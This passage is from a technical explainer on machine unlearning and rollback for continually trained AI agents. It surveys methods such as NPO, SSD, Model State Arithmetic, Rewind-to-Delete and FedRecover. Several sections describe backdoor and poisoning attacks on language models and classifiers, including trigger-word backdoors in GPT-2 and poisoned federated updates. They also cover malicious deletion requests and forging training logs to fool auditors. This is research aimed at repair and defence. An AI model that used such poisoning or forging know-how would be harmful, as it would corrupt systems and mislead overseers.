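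The H for a whole language model is too large to store, so LLMEraser applies influence-function updates only to adapters. Even the 131,000-number adapter from the first section has an H with about 17 billion entries, so practical methods approximate the step without constructing the full H. Ren and colleagues describe one that takes estimates of the second derivatives from Sophia, an optimizer that already calculates them, so getting them requires little extra computation.

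### What each method needs

| Method | Data and models | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | A few passes over the forget set |
| NPO | Forget set, model before unlearning | The same, plus the old model's probabilities |
| Either one with a retain term | Also a sample of retained examples | Grows with the size of the sample |
| RMU | Forget set, retained sample, model before unlearning | Training a few layers on both sets |
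| Influence update | Forget set, enough retained data to estimate H | Estimating H, then one step |

Except for influence updates, the compute these methods need depends mostly on the size of the forget set, because they don't have to go through the rest of the history. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that many methods with a retain term sample about as much retained data as there is data to forget. If 400 of the refund agent's 20,000 episodes are bad, one pass over those and an equal number of retained episodes covers 800 episodes, or 4% of the total. Harder tasks may need a much larger retained sample, which would reduce the compute saved.

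An agent's forget set is often larger than it first appears. Approximate unlearning targets only the episodes in that set, so the operator has to add any derived data that carries the fault. If the fault began months ago, this data could make up most of the agent's history.

### Why the order of training matters

Gradient ascent and NPO need no training history, so an operator with poor logs can use them. Yu and colleagues argue that without this history, the methods can't reliably reach the retrained reference. Two models may have trained on the same examples in different orders and therefore need different corrections, but a method that uses only gradients from the forget set treats them alike.

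In the one-weight model, suppose the two good examples come first and the bad one last. The weight goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 5.75. With the bad example first, it ended at 2.75. Retraining without the bad example gives 1.5 in either order, so unlearning should bring both weights to 1.5. One ascent step on the bad example instead takes 5.75 to 3.625 and 2.75 to −0.875. This widens the gap between the weights from 3 to 4.5, and the next step widens it to 6.75.

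Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression with more weights than data points. They train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then apply gradient ascent on the same forget set to both. Let dₜ be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new data after t steps. Once t is large enough,

dₜ ≥ C · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and on the initial difference between the models. The difference therefore grows exponentially, and after enough steps at least one of the models must be far from the retrained reference. In the one-weight example, the squared difference is exactly 9 · 1.5²ᵗ.

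The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, or certified methods with stronger access to the data or model. It also does not apply to the first few steps, and in practice operators stop early to avoid ruining the model.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. Refusal training came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages always kept the same order. Retraining without the refusal stage would therefore give the same reference model wherever that stage had been, apart from random variation. They then unlearned the refusals for one epoch (a single pass over the data).

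The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 rewordings of it.

| Position of refusal training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If these are natural logarithms, a fall of 2.9 makes a refusal about 19 times less likely, and a fall of 14.9 makes it nearly three million times less likely. Both cases used the same data and unlearning procedure.

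Yu and colleagues call the slow unlearning of recent training data the recency effect. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in their published scores, unlearning was slowest when refusal training came last. The two exceptions both used SimNPO on Qwen models, and the paper mentions only one of them.

Part of the explanation may be that a model fits its newest data well, which makes the gradients on that data small and each ascent step small too. In the one-weight model, the bad example's gradient is −4.25 when it came last and −7.25 when it came first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because among the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues found pairs that made almost identical predictions when unlearning began and still diverged.

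A high forget score also does not prove that the repair was good. When refusal training came first, gradient ascent changed the average log-probability of the correct answers about fictional authors by 2.5, compared with 0.7 when refusal training came last. The larger score came with more damage to knowledge that the model should have kept. Yu and colleagues did not measure which of the four models ended up closest to the retrained reference, so the experiment shows only that the models ended up different from one another.

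Training order can even affect what the model forgets. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six orders. They then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. The other unsafe wording also became improbable in two of the orders, but in the other four only the targeted wording did. An operator who tested only the exact wording from the forget set would have approved all six models.

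The newest bad data is likely to be the hardest to unlearn, but rolling it back requires the least replay. In the one-weight model with the bad example last, restoring the checkpoint from just before it gives exactly 1.5, with nothing to replay. If the refund agent's operator discovers on Thursday that Wednesday's update was bad, and Tuesday's checkpoint still exists, there is little reason to try anything else. Approximate unlearning becomes more attractive as the bad data gets older and replay takes longer, although by then there is also more derived data to deal with.

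The evidence for the recency effect comes from refusal training in four large stages. An agent's updates are smaller, more numerous and more similar to one another, so the effect may be weaker for agents.

### Removing poison the operator has found

Deliberate poisoning is a good test of unlearning because the harm is measurable. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under favorable conditions. The forget set contained every poisoned example and nothing else, and each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute.

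They used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 50,000 photos, and GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million parameters, on 25,000 film reviews. There were four attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Intended effect | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Makes subtle changes to some images | The model does worse in general | ResNet-18 |
| Targeted | Makes subtle changes to some images | The model misclassifies particular images | ResNet-18 |
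| Backdoor | Alters reviews that contain a trigger word, such as "Disney" | The model gives reviews with that word the label the attacker chose | GPT-2 |
| Gaussian | Adds random noise to some examples and keeps a copy of the noise | No visible harm, but a measurable trace | Both |

The Gaussian attack serves more to measure the influence of poisoned data than to harm the model. For each poisoned example, the researchers take the clean version and calculate how the model's loss would change with each part of the input. They then compare this with the noise they added, which gives a score. If the model has never trained on that noise, the two are unrelated and the average score is about 0. An average away from 0 means that the noise has affected the weights.

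Three of the eight methods continue training on the clean data, one with added noise and another only in the last few layers. A fourth retrains the last layers from scratch. The others are gradient ascent, two methods that combine forgetting with further training on clean data, and selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

None of the eight methods could undo all the attacks, and none fully removed the Gaussian poison from either model. In one example with 750 noisy images (1.5% of the training set), the strength of the trace was 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after further training on clean data with added noise, so about two thirds of it remained. A method that worked well on one task or attack could fail on another. Most of the methods still passed a standard check for whether a model has trained on an example, so an auditor using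 only that check would have approved them.

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations, which they support with experiments on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so a small compute budget isn't enough to bring them back. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects. For example, if a text classifier has one weight for each word and a trigger word appears only in poisoned reviews, the gradient for that word's weight is zero on every clean review, so further training on clean reviews doesn't change it. In real networks, many words share the same weights, so the separation between the effects of clean and poisoned data is less complete.

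This result is discouraging for an agent's operator because a backdoor may persist as the agent trains on good episodes, which may never contain the trigger. However, the models were small, and the methods tested did not include NPO. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark that includes poisoned image classifiers, also found that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of mislabelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy.

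### When some of the poison is still hidden

Operators rarely find all the poisoned data, so the forget set usually contains only the bad examples that someone has discovered, and the rest remain in the retain set. Goel and colleagues introduced the term corrective machine unlearning in 2024 for repairing a model in this situation, according to *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024).

Finding only some of the poison changes which method is best. Retraining from scratch is normally the standard of success, but in this case it trains the new model on the undiscovered poison. Suppose 2% of the data is poisoned and the operator finds half. The retain set is still about 1% poisoned, which may be enough for a backdoor. Replay and sharded retraining have the same weakness, because exact unlearning guarantees removal only of the examples the operator has identified. A retain term can fail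 in the same way. In tests by Goel and colleagues, two well-known methods that protect the retain set had limited success, and only when the operator had found at least 80% of the poison.

SSD did better because it doesn't train on the retain set. It estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole, for example from the average squared gradient. If a weight's importance to the forget set is more than α times its importance to the whole, SSD multiplies the weight by

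min(λ · I_all / I_forget, 1)

where the two I's are the importances and λ is another setting. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 1. A weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set shrinks to 2% of its value, while one that is 5 times as important stays as it is. Hidden poison has little effect on I_all because it is a small part of the data. If it uses the same trigger as the known poison, shrinking the weights behind the trigger disables both.

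However, SSD often damages the model because small errors in the importance estimates make it shrink the wrong weights. Schoepf and colleagues changed the calculation to produce fewer extreme values. They also added a way to choose the settings without knowing how much poison there is. It adjusts how aggressive the unlearning is based on how the model's accuracy on the known poison falls, then goes slightly further to account for undiscovered poison.

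They tested this on two image classifiers with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the training data poisoned. The attacker's trigger was a small pattern of white pixels. The number of poisoned images known ranged from one to all of them. On average, their method restored the correct answer for 93.7% of the poisoned images, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for full retraining. It lowered the model's general accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

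The figure for retraining is an average over cases where the operator knew about very little of the poison and cases where the operator knew about all of it. Retraining removes the trigger once all the poison is known, so the comparison is an argument against relying on a partial search, not against retraining in general.

SSD was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it could not handle every attack even with complete information. The difference probably comes from the kind of poison. A patch of white pixels is the same in every poisoned image, so the model can process it with a small group of weights that SSD can find. Subtle changes that differ from image to image probably spread their influence over many weights.

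By the same reasoning, the method should suit an agent whose poisoned episodes all contain one trigger phrase. It would be less suitable for an agent that has picked up a general tendency, such as granting refunds too readily, because the weights behind that tendency also support useful behavior. This is not established, because the tests did not include agents or language models. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead applies influence functions to poisoned image classifiers. It also discusses clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot.

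### Recovering what the bad data overwrote

Bad data often replaces something the model had learned earlier. The refund agent may have applied the deadline correctly for months before training on the faulty reward changed its behavior. Its operator wants the old behavior back, and making the new behavior less likely may not restore it.

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) built the *RESTOR* benchmark for this. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as places of birth, and measured how many a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got right. They then trained the model on 3,000 passages containing false versions of those facts, with each false version appearing about 60 times. They applied three unlearning methods to the corrupted model and repeated the test. The methods used the false passages as the data to unlearn and some general web text as the data to retain, but no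 documents with the correct facts.

The third method, KL in the table, pushes the model's predictions on the false passages as far as possible from the corrupted model's. The results are for passages that mixed five false facts with four true ones about other subjects.

| | Accuracy on the facts | Overwritten facts recovered | Surviving facts damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8% | | |
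| Corrupted model | 45.7% | | |
| After gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| After KL | 42.0% | 39.2% | 26.3% |
| After NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 3.7% |

Gradient ascent made the model forget most of the false answers, but usually left it giving other wrong ones. When gradient ascent lowered the probability of a false birthplace, the probability shifted to other plausible places rather than the correct one. NPO restored almost three quarters of the overwritten facts without training on the correct versions, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

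NPO's success is compatible with the recency effect, even though the false passages were the last thing the model had trained on. Yu and colleagues measured how far unlearning progresses in a single epoch, while Rezaei and colleagues chose their settings to give good results. Slow unlearning may still succeed if it continues for long enough.

They made that choice by checking 10% of the facts against the correct answers. An agent's operator can do the same only with test cases where the right action is known, and without them has no obvious way to tell when to stop.

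Recovery also depends on how well the model originally knew something. Rezaei and colleagues found that the model usually recovered the kinds of facts it had known well, such as people's citizenship and languages, but mostly did not recover the kinds it had been unsure about, such as causes of death and awards. An agent would presumably recover a habit built over months of consistent practice more easily than a skill it had just started to learn.

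The weaker methods, KL and gradient ascent, worked better with a more precise forget set. When Rezaei and colleagues unlearned passages containing only the false facts, instead of passages that mixed true and false ones, KL's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 57.7% and gradient ascent's from 35.3% to 47.5%. NPO's fell slightly, from 63.4% to 60.5%. This supports marking the faulty action within an episode if the operator uses KL or gradient ascent.

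All three methods failed when the corruption was less orderly. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in encyclopedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that passages about various men called John, for example, became passages about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and after unlearning it was between 28.4% and 32.4%. A single faulty rule that pushes the refund agent in one direction resembles the first experiment, while a broken logging system that attaches customers' messages to the wrong orders would be more like the second.

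In the benchmark, the false facts were in a LoRA adapter on a frozen model, so simply removing the adapter would have restored the original model exactly. Approximate unlearning is worth its risks only if the adapter, or the weights, also contain later learning that the operator wants to keep. Rezaei and colleagues did not train their model on good data after corrupting it, so their results don't show how much of that learning would survive.

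### Side effects and repeated use

Some side effects of unlearning may be worse in agents, because agents read long prompts that mix many kinds of material. Ren and colleagues report that when a prompt paired a question from the forget set with an ordinary question, unlearned models often failed to answer the ordinary one too. The models had apparently learned to detect the forgotten material and respond as if they lacked the answer whenever it appeared. A refund agent that had unlearned one customer's records this way might fail at a whole task because that customer's name appeared in an old email.

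Forgetting can also spread to related subjects. Ren and colleagues mention models that unlearned answers about theft and then stopped giving answers about making bombs. That was welcome in a safety experiment, but the same effect could make the refund agent less likely to grant valid refunds.

Later training on harmless data can bring the forgotten material back, and an agent that trains every night would face this risk immediately. If the unlearning steps also share the optimizer's running averages with ordinary training, the reversed gradients continue to affect the next updates. Ren and colleagues describe a method that keeps separate optimizers for forgetting and retaining. An agent's operator could similarly use a separate optimizer for the unlearning round and discard it afterwards.

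Damage adds up when an operator unlearns repeatedly. Ren and colleagues give the example of a method that lowers a model's performance by 3% each time, which would leave 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the original performance after 20 rounds. This figure is calculated rather than measured, but they add that the loss per round is often much greater than 3%. An agent updated every five hours would reach 20 rounds within a year if only one update in 87 required unlearning. The calculation leaves out the agent's ordinary training between rounds, which might repair some of the damage.

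One way to avoid the build-up is to unlearn the data from all requests so far together, starting each time from a copy of the model that has never been through unlearning. This works for a model that has finished training. An agent keeps training, so the copy soon becomes outdated, and the operator would have to replay every update made since. It then makes more sense to go back a little further and do an exact replay without the bad data. Grouping several requests into one weekly round is more practical, as long as the agent can work safely in the meantime.

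Attackers can use deletion requests to damage a model. Ren and colleagues cite work in which someone did this by poisoning the data submitted for unlearning. If a malicious customer persuades the refund shop to delete 50 good episodes, a replay only loses the benefit of those episodes, but gradient ascent trains the agent against correct behavior. An operator who uses approximate unlearning should therefore check the forget set as carefully as any other training data.

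## Using old checkpoints to guide unlearning

Even if a full replay from an old checkpoint is too expensive, the checkpoint can make unlearning more accurate because it preserves the model's state from before the bad data changed it.

### Subtracting a forget vector

Model State Arithmetic (MSA) uses a clean checkpoint to measure what the bad data does to a model that has never seen it. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, developed it for language models. It works like this:

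1. Load a checkpoint from before the model first trained on the forget set. Call its weights θ₀.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it on the forget set alone, which gives new weights θ₁.
3. Calculate the difference, θ₁ − θ₀. This is the forget vector, and it has one number for each weight in the model.
4. Subtract a multiple of the forget vector from the current weights.

The operator can also fine-tune a second copy of the checkpoint on some retained data, which gives weights θ₂ and a retain vector, θ₂ − θ₀. The repaired model is then

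θ_new = θ_current − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

where the operator chooses α and β. The retained sample only needs to be about as large as the forget set, so the compute doesn't depend on how long the agent has been learning. Trying other values of α and β takes no further training, only some arithmetic and another test.

The result depends heavily on α. In the one-weight model, fine-tuning the original weight of 0 on the bad example moves it to 5, so the forget vector is 5. Subtracting all of it (α = 1) from the current weight of 2.75 gives −2.25, the same wrong result as subtracting the bad example's original step. The two good examples had already undone three quarters of the bad example's effect, so the right α is 0.25, which gives 1.5. In a real model, nobody knows how much of the effect remains, so the operator has to find α by testing.

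Amnesiac unlearning, an older method, uses no such multiple. It stores the change that each batch makes to the weights and later subtracts the changes made by the bad batches. For a model with 8 billion weights, each stored change would take about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. Rezaei and colleagues know of no attempt to use the method on a large language model.

Task-vector negation needs no old checkpoint. It fine-tunes the contaminated model further on the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in the weights. But this model has already learned the bad data, so training on it again may move the weights in a different direction from the first time.

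A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates this. Both start at 0, and a bad example pulls both towards 10. One training step moves *a* 90% of the way and *b* 10% of the way, so the contaminated weights are 9 and 1. Fine-tuning the old checkpoint on the same example gives a forget vector of (9, 1), and subtracting it returns both weights to 0. Fine-tuning the contaminated model moves each weight by another 0.9, which gives a vector of (0.9, 0.9). Subtracting ten times this vector returns *a* to 0 but takes *b* to −8, and no multiple returns both to 0.

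### Results on false facts and fictional authors

The MSA paper tests the method on two models using RESTOR, the benchmark that overwrites a model's knowledge of famous people with false facts. Three of the four researchers behind MSA had also worked on RESTOR. The table shows accuracy on the original facts.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false facts | 64.8% | 49.8% |
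| Contaminated | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| After MSA, using the checkpoint just before the false facts | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| After MSA, using the earliest checkpoint tested | 59.4% | 45.7% |
| After NPO | 48.5% | 34.7% |
| After task-vector negation | 44.5% | 38.5% |

The 64.0% result is less impressive than it looks because the Llama model trained only on the false passages after that checkpoint. Restoring the checkpoint would have given the full 64.8%. The forget vector comes from repeating the same training, so subtracting it with α near 1 almost cancels the contamination by construction. The 59.4% result is more informative because it used the base model from before Llama's instruction training and still recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

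MSA's lead over NPO is also uncertain. In the original RESTOR tests, NPO recovered most of the accuracy that a similar Llama model had lost, though those tests put the false facts in a LoRA adapter and used different settings. In the newer comparison, Rezaei and colleagues tuned only how long NPO ran, keeping its learning rate and retain-term weight fixed.

TOFU is a harder test because the model must also keep what it learned from good data. The researchers train a model on facts about 200 fictional authors, then try to make it forget 20 of them. The old checkpoint contains no facts about the other 180 either. For each answer, GPT-4o picked the closest match among the true answer, several wrong ones and the answer of a model retrained without the 20 authors. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the base model as MSA's checkpoint.

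| | Forgotten authors: no longer gives the true answer | Forgotten authors: matches the retrained model | Other authors: still answers well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 82% | 45% | 92% |
| NPO | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| RMU | 86% | 12% | 99% |
| Task-vector negation | 80% | 27% | 51% |

MSA matched the retrained model more often than the other methods, but on fewer than half the questions. A perfect score may be unrealistic because the retrained model was not trained on data about these authors and produces made-up answers, and a second retrained model might produce different ones.

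RMU caused the most forgetting and the least damage, but the resulting model often refused to answer, so it rarely behaved like the retrained model. Rezaei and colleagues note that a refusal can reveal that something was in the forget set.

MSA lost its advantage when the forget set was very small. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget only two authors, MSA matched the retrained model on 35% to 38% of questions, while NPO and task-vector negation each matched it on 40%. The difference may be chance because there were so few questions, but the result gives no reason to prefer MSA for removing a few episodes.

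In the TOFU tests, the researchers chose α and β partly by how closely the results matched the retrained model on a held-out 15% of the evaluation data. They also used this comparison to tune the other methods. An operator has no retrained model to compare with.

### Which checkpoint to use

The checkpoint doesn't have to come from immediately before the bad data. OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its original training on about 4 trillion tokens, so Rezaei and colleagues could test several distances on TOFU:

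| Tokens the checkpoint had trained on | Matches the retrained model | Still answers well about other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 31% | 64% |
| 2,207 billion | 40% | 85% |
| 3,691 billion | 44% | 85% |
| 3,859 billion | 45% | 83% |
| About 4 trillion (just before TOFU) | 42% | 82% |

Using a checkpoint from a few hundred billion tokens earlier did no harm, but the most distant checkpoint did clearly worse, except on RESTOR, where it still worked well. The researchers suggest this is because false facts about famous people produce an unusually distinctive forget vector.

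Agents usually keep learning after the bad data arrives, so the order of training matters too. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model was trained on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. The later training weakened its memory of all the authors. Before any unlearning, it no longer gave the true answer to 48% of questions about the authors it was meant to forget, compared with 5% for a similar model without the extra training. MSA raised this share to 83%, the same as for the retrained model, when it used the checkpoint from just before TOFU. It reached 73% with the checkpoint from after TOFU, which had already been trained on the bad data.

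The same pattern appeared when the model trained on TOFU, then web text, then TOFU again. Checkpoints from before the first exposure matched the retrained model on 37% to 38% of questions, and later ones on 30% to 35%. This training sequence resembles that of an agent that learns a fault and then trains on derived data that repeats it. If bisection places the first bad update too late, the operator may compute the forget vector from a contaminated checkpoint. These results suggest this would weaken the repair but not make it fail completely.

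Rezaei and colleagues also explain why they don't use a clean checkpoint as the final model. Like any plain rollback, that would lose whatever the model learned later. If the refund agent had learned little of value since update 35, a plain rollback would be safer than MSA.

### Rewinding part of the way

Unlike MSA, *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) guarantees how close the result will be to the retrained reference, for a simple kind of training in which the model trains for T steps and uses the whole dataset at every step. To remove some examples, the operator goes back K steps, trains for K steps on the retained data and adds random noise to every weight. The operator also adds noise to the original model before anyone uses it.

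Unlike rollback, this starts from a contaminated checkpoint, because even the first step used the bad data. Suppose the one-weight model trains on the average of its three examples at every step, with a learning rate of 0.5. With the bad example included, the weight goes from 0 to 2.33, 3.5 and 4.08. Without it, three steps would have taken the weight to 1.75. Before adding noise, rewinding gives:

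| Steps rewound | Starting weight | Weight after retraining | Distance from 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.08 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 |

The noise hides the remaining distance between the unlearned model and a retrained one. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set of possible weights, the probability that unlearning produces weights in that set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same holds with the two swapped. With ε = 0.1 and a tiny δ, these probabilities differ by at most about 11%, so someone examining the model would learn very little about which procedure produced it.

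The standard deviation of the noise is

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

h(K) = [(1 + ηLn/(n − m))ᵀ⁻ᴷ − 1] · (1 + ηL)ᴷ

Here m is the number of bad examples out of n, G is an upper limit on the size of any example's gradient, L is an upper limit on how fast the gradients change as the weights move, and η is the learning rate. A stricter guarantee (a smaller ε) needs more noise, and so does a larger share of bad data. As K grows, h(K) falls, reaching zero when K = T, where the method is ordinary retraining with no noise.

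The required noise can fall slowly as the operator rewinds further. If ηL is 0.01 and the share of bad data is tiny, h(K) is about 1.01ᵀ − 1.01ᴷ. For a run of 100 steps, rewinding 50 steps still requires 62% of the noise needed without rewinding, and rewinding 90 requires 15%. For a run of 1,000 steps, rewinding 900 still requires 63%, and the noise needed without rewinding is about 12,000 times as large as in the shorter run. Real models may end up much closer together than this worst-case formula assumes, but the operator has to add the full amount of noise to claim the guarantee.

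Mu and Klabjan tested small classifiers by removing all the data from certain people, which made up 1% to 2% of the total. One network was trained to classify the gender of 100 celebrities from photos. Its score on test data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.984 originally and between 0.948 and 0.953 after unlearning with a noise level of 0.01. A network fully retrained without noise also scored 0.984, so the noise caused most of the drop. On hospital records, the same noise made almost no difference.

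A noise level of 0.01 is about 40 times the typical per-weight difference that X found between ways of leaving out bad examples. How much noise a language-model agent could tolerate is unknown.

The guarantee assumes that training uses plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset, with smooth losses, bounded gradients and a sufficiently small learning rate. The experiments didn't fully meet these conditions, because they used large batches instead of the whole dataset at each step. *Descend or Rewind?* (2025) extends the theory to training in batches. It also compares rewinding with a method that continues training the current weights on the retained data, and finds rewinding more suitable for nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks.

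The theory still doesn't cover two features of agent training. The proof relies on steps proportional to the gradient, but Adam can turn a small difference between two gradients into a large difference between two steps. The proof also compares two runs on a fixed dataset, one with the bad examples and one without, so it doesn't account for derived data.

If the operator didn't save a checkpoint, Mu and Klabjan show how to reconstruct one by solving the training rule backwards:

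θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + η · g(θₜ)

This resembles gradient ascent, except that the gradient is taken at the earlier, unknown weights. In the example above, solving the equation from 4.08 gives exactly 3.5, whereas a gradient-ascent step gives 3.79. The method needs the complete original dataset, including the bad examples, and it applies only to plain gradient descent with a small learning rate.

### Correcting stored updates in federated learning

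In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or sensors. Each client calculates an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates into a new model. A malicious client can send harmful updates for many rounds before the server detects it. Retraining without that client would require every honest client to repeat its work.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce this work by having the server store every version of the model and every client's updates. After finding the malicious clients, the server starts again from the initial model and estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

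new gradient ≈ old gradient + H · (recovered weights − old weights)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of that client's loss. The server estimates H's effect from how the client's gradients changed in earlier rounds, without ever constructing H.

This correction addresses the reason simple subtraction fails, which is that the good gradients were computed at contaminated weights. In the one-weight model, the first good example's old gradient was 3, at a weight of 5. The recovered weight is 0 and H is 1, so the corrected gradient is 3 + (0 − 5) = −2, and the next step moves the weight to 1. The second good example's gradient was 1.5, at a weight of 3.5. It becomes 1.5 + (1 − 3.5) = −1, which moves the weight to 1.5, the correct result. Reusing the old gradients unchanged would have given −2.25. Cao and colleagues also tried this on real models, and the results were little better than random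 guessing.

In a neural network, H changes as the weights move, and the errors accumulate. The server therefore asks the clients for real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In one test, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits, and the backdoor worked every time. After recovery, it worked 1% of the time and the model misread 7% of digits. Full retraining gave the same results, but recovery took the clients 88% less work.

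Storage is the main drawback. The experiments needed up to 200 GB for small models. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, even with ResNet-20, a very small image classifier.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes Crab, a method that stores about 42% as much as FedRecover and doesn't go back to the beginning of training. Crab keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those, the 70% of client updates that agreed best with the combined update. After an attack, it estimates how much the malicious clients had influenced each stored model and restores the latest one where their accumulated influence was at most 30% of the honest clients' influence.

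The honest clients then calculate new updates from the restored model. The server keeps the direction of each new update but scales it to the length of the old one. Those lengths can still carry some of the bad data's effect. In the one-weight model, the old steps had lengths of 1.5 and 0.75, so recovery from 0 would reach 2.25, not 1.5.

Jiang and colleagues tested Crab with 20 clients over 40 rounds. When half the clients were malicious, accuracy on handwritten digits was 46.7% before recovery, 88.1% after Crab and 93.3% after full retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten digits. But Crab usually had to go back to round 2 or 3 when half the clients were malicious, and to rounds 5 to 7 when fewer were. Restoring a model with much more influence from the malicious clients made accuracy unstable, because that model already contained the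 backdoor.

The paper calls this recovery certified because it proves an upper bound on the distance between Crab's model and a retrained one. But the proof starts both models from the restored checkpoint, so the bound doesn't account for any contamination already in that checkpoint. FedRecover's proof compares its model with one retrained from the beginning, but it requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

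### Applying these methods to one agent

MSA is the easiest of these methods to use on an agent, because it needs only a clean checkpoint and the bad episodes. The refund agent's operator could load the checkpoint from update 35, fine-tune it on the wrongly granted late refunds, including those in the derived data, and subtract α times the resulting weight change from the current weights. Testing the agent on late requests it should refuse and valid requests it should still grant would help the operator choose α.

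If the agent uses LoRA adapters, the operator has to multiply each adapter's two thin matrices together before subtracting. Subtracting the thin matrices separately gives a different result, because the change to the model is their product.

FedRecover is harder to adapt. A server receives a separate update from each client and can leave out the malicious ones, but an agent's trainer normally adds up the gradients from good and bad episodes before storing anything. The operator would need to store separate gradients for each source of data from the beginning. This might be practical with small adapters, but at 8 billion weights each stored gradient takes about 16 GB. FedRecover also saves work mainly by moving it from weak devices to a powerful server, but an operator who trains a single agent has to do all the computation either way.

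An honest client's data also doesn't depend on the shared model. The digits stored on a phone stay the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, so correcting the gradients is enough. Even a perfectly corrected gradient on an agent's derived data would teach the restored agent to imitate the contaminated one, so the operator has to deal with that data first, as in an ordinary replay.

Crab's idea of accepting a slightly contaminated checkpoint could reduce how much training an agent's operator has to replay. If a few misread dates entered training at update 10 but had almost no effect until update 40, restoring the checkpoint from update 35 might be good enough. The same approach would be a poor choice for private data, where the aim is to remove all of the data's influence, or for a backdoor, which needs very little poisoned data to work.

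## Testing whether the bad data's influence is gone

An operator who has repaired an agent needs evidence that the repair worked. After replay or sharded retraining, the main evidence is a record showing that training left out the bad data. Approximate unlearning can't produce such a record because it starts from weights that were trained on the bad data, so the operator has to rely on tests of the agent's behavior.

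### Why the weights can't settle the question

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a model was trained on a particular example, because different data can produce the same weights. In the one-weight model, one step on the bad example (target 10) moves the weight from 0 to 5. So does one step on a batch of two good examples with targets 8 and 12, if the trainer averages their gradients.

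If the operator is dishonest, an ordinary training log doesn't prove that the model was trained without the bad example either. An auditor can check a log of the weights and batch at every step by rerunning some of the steps. But the operator can keep the recorded weights and replace each logged batch that contained the bad example with one that produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A near match passes because the auditor has to allow for rounding differences between computers.

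Large batches make forging easier. If single-example updates have a total variance of σ², the probability that the average update of a batch of b random examples is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

σ² / (bε²)

Large batches therefore tend to give similar steps regardless of which examples they contain. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one that produced weights closest to the logged ones. With 1,000 images per batch, the weights after a forged step differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶. The researchers did not test language models, and they acknowledge that a stricter check might catch this particular attack.

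### What an auditable record contains

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can prove only that they followed a suitable procedure, and only if outsiders can check it. X's replay experiments show what such a record might contain:

- the identifiers of the deleted examples
- hashes of the starting checkpoint, including the optimizer's values
- the order of the examples, with the seeds and learning rates
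- the versions of the software, model and data, and the type of hardware
- a count of the examples removed and kept, with a check that no deleted identifier remains in the replay data
- hashes of the final weights and optimizer values

An agent's operator should add which episodes count as derived data and what happened to them.

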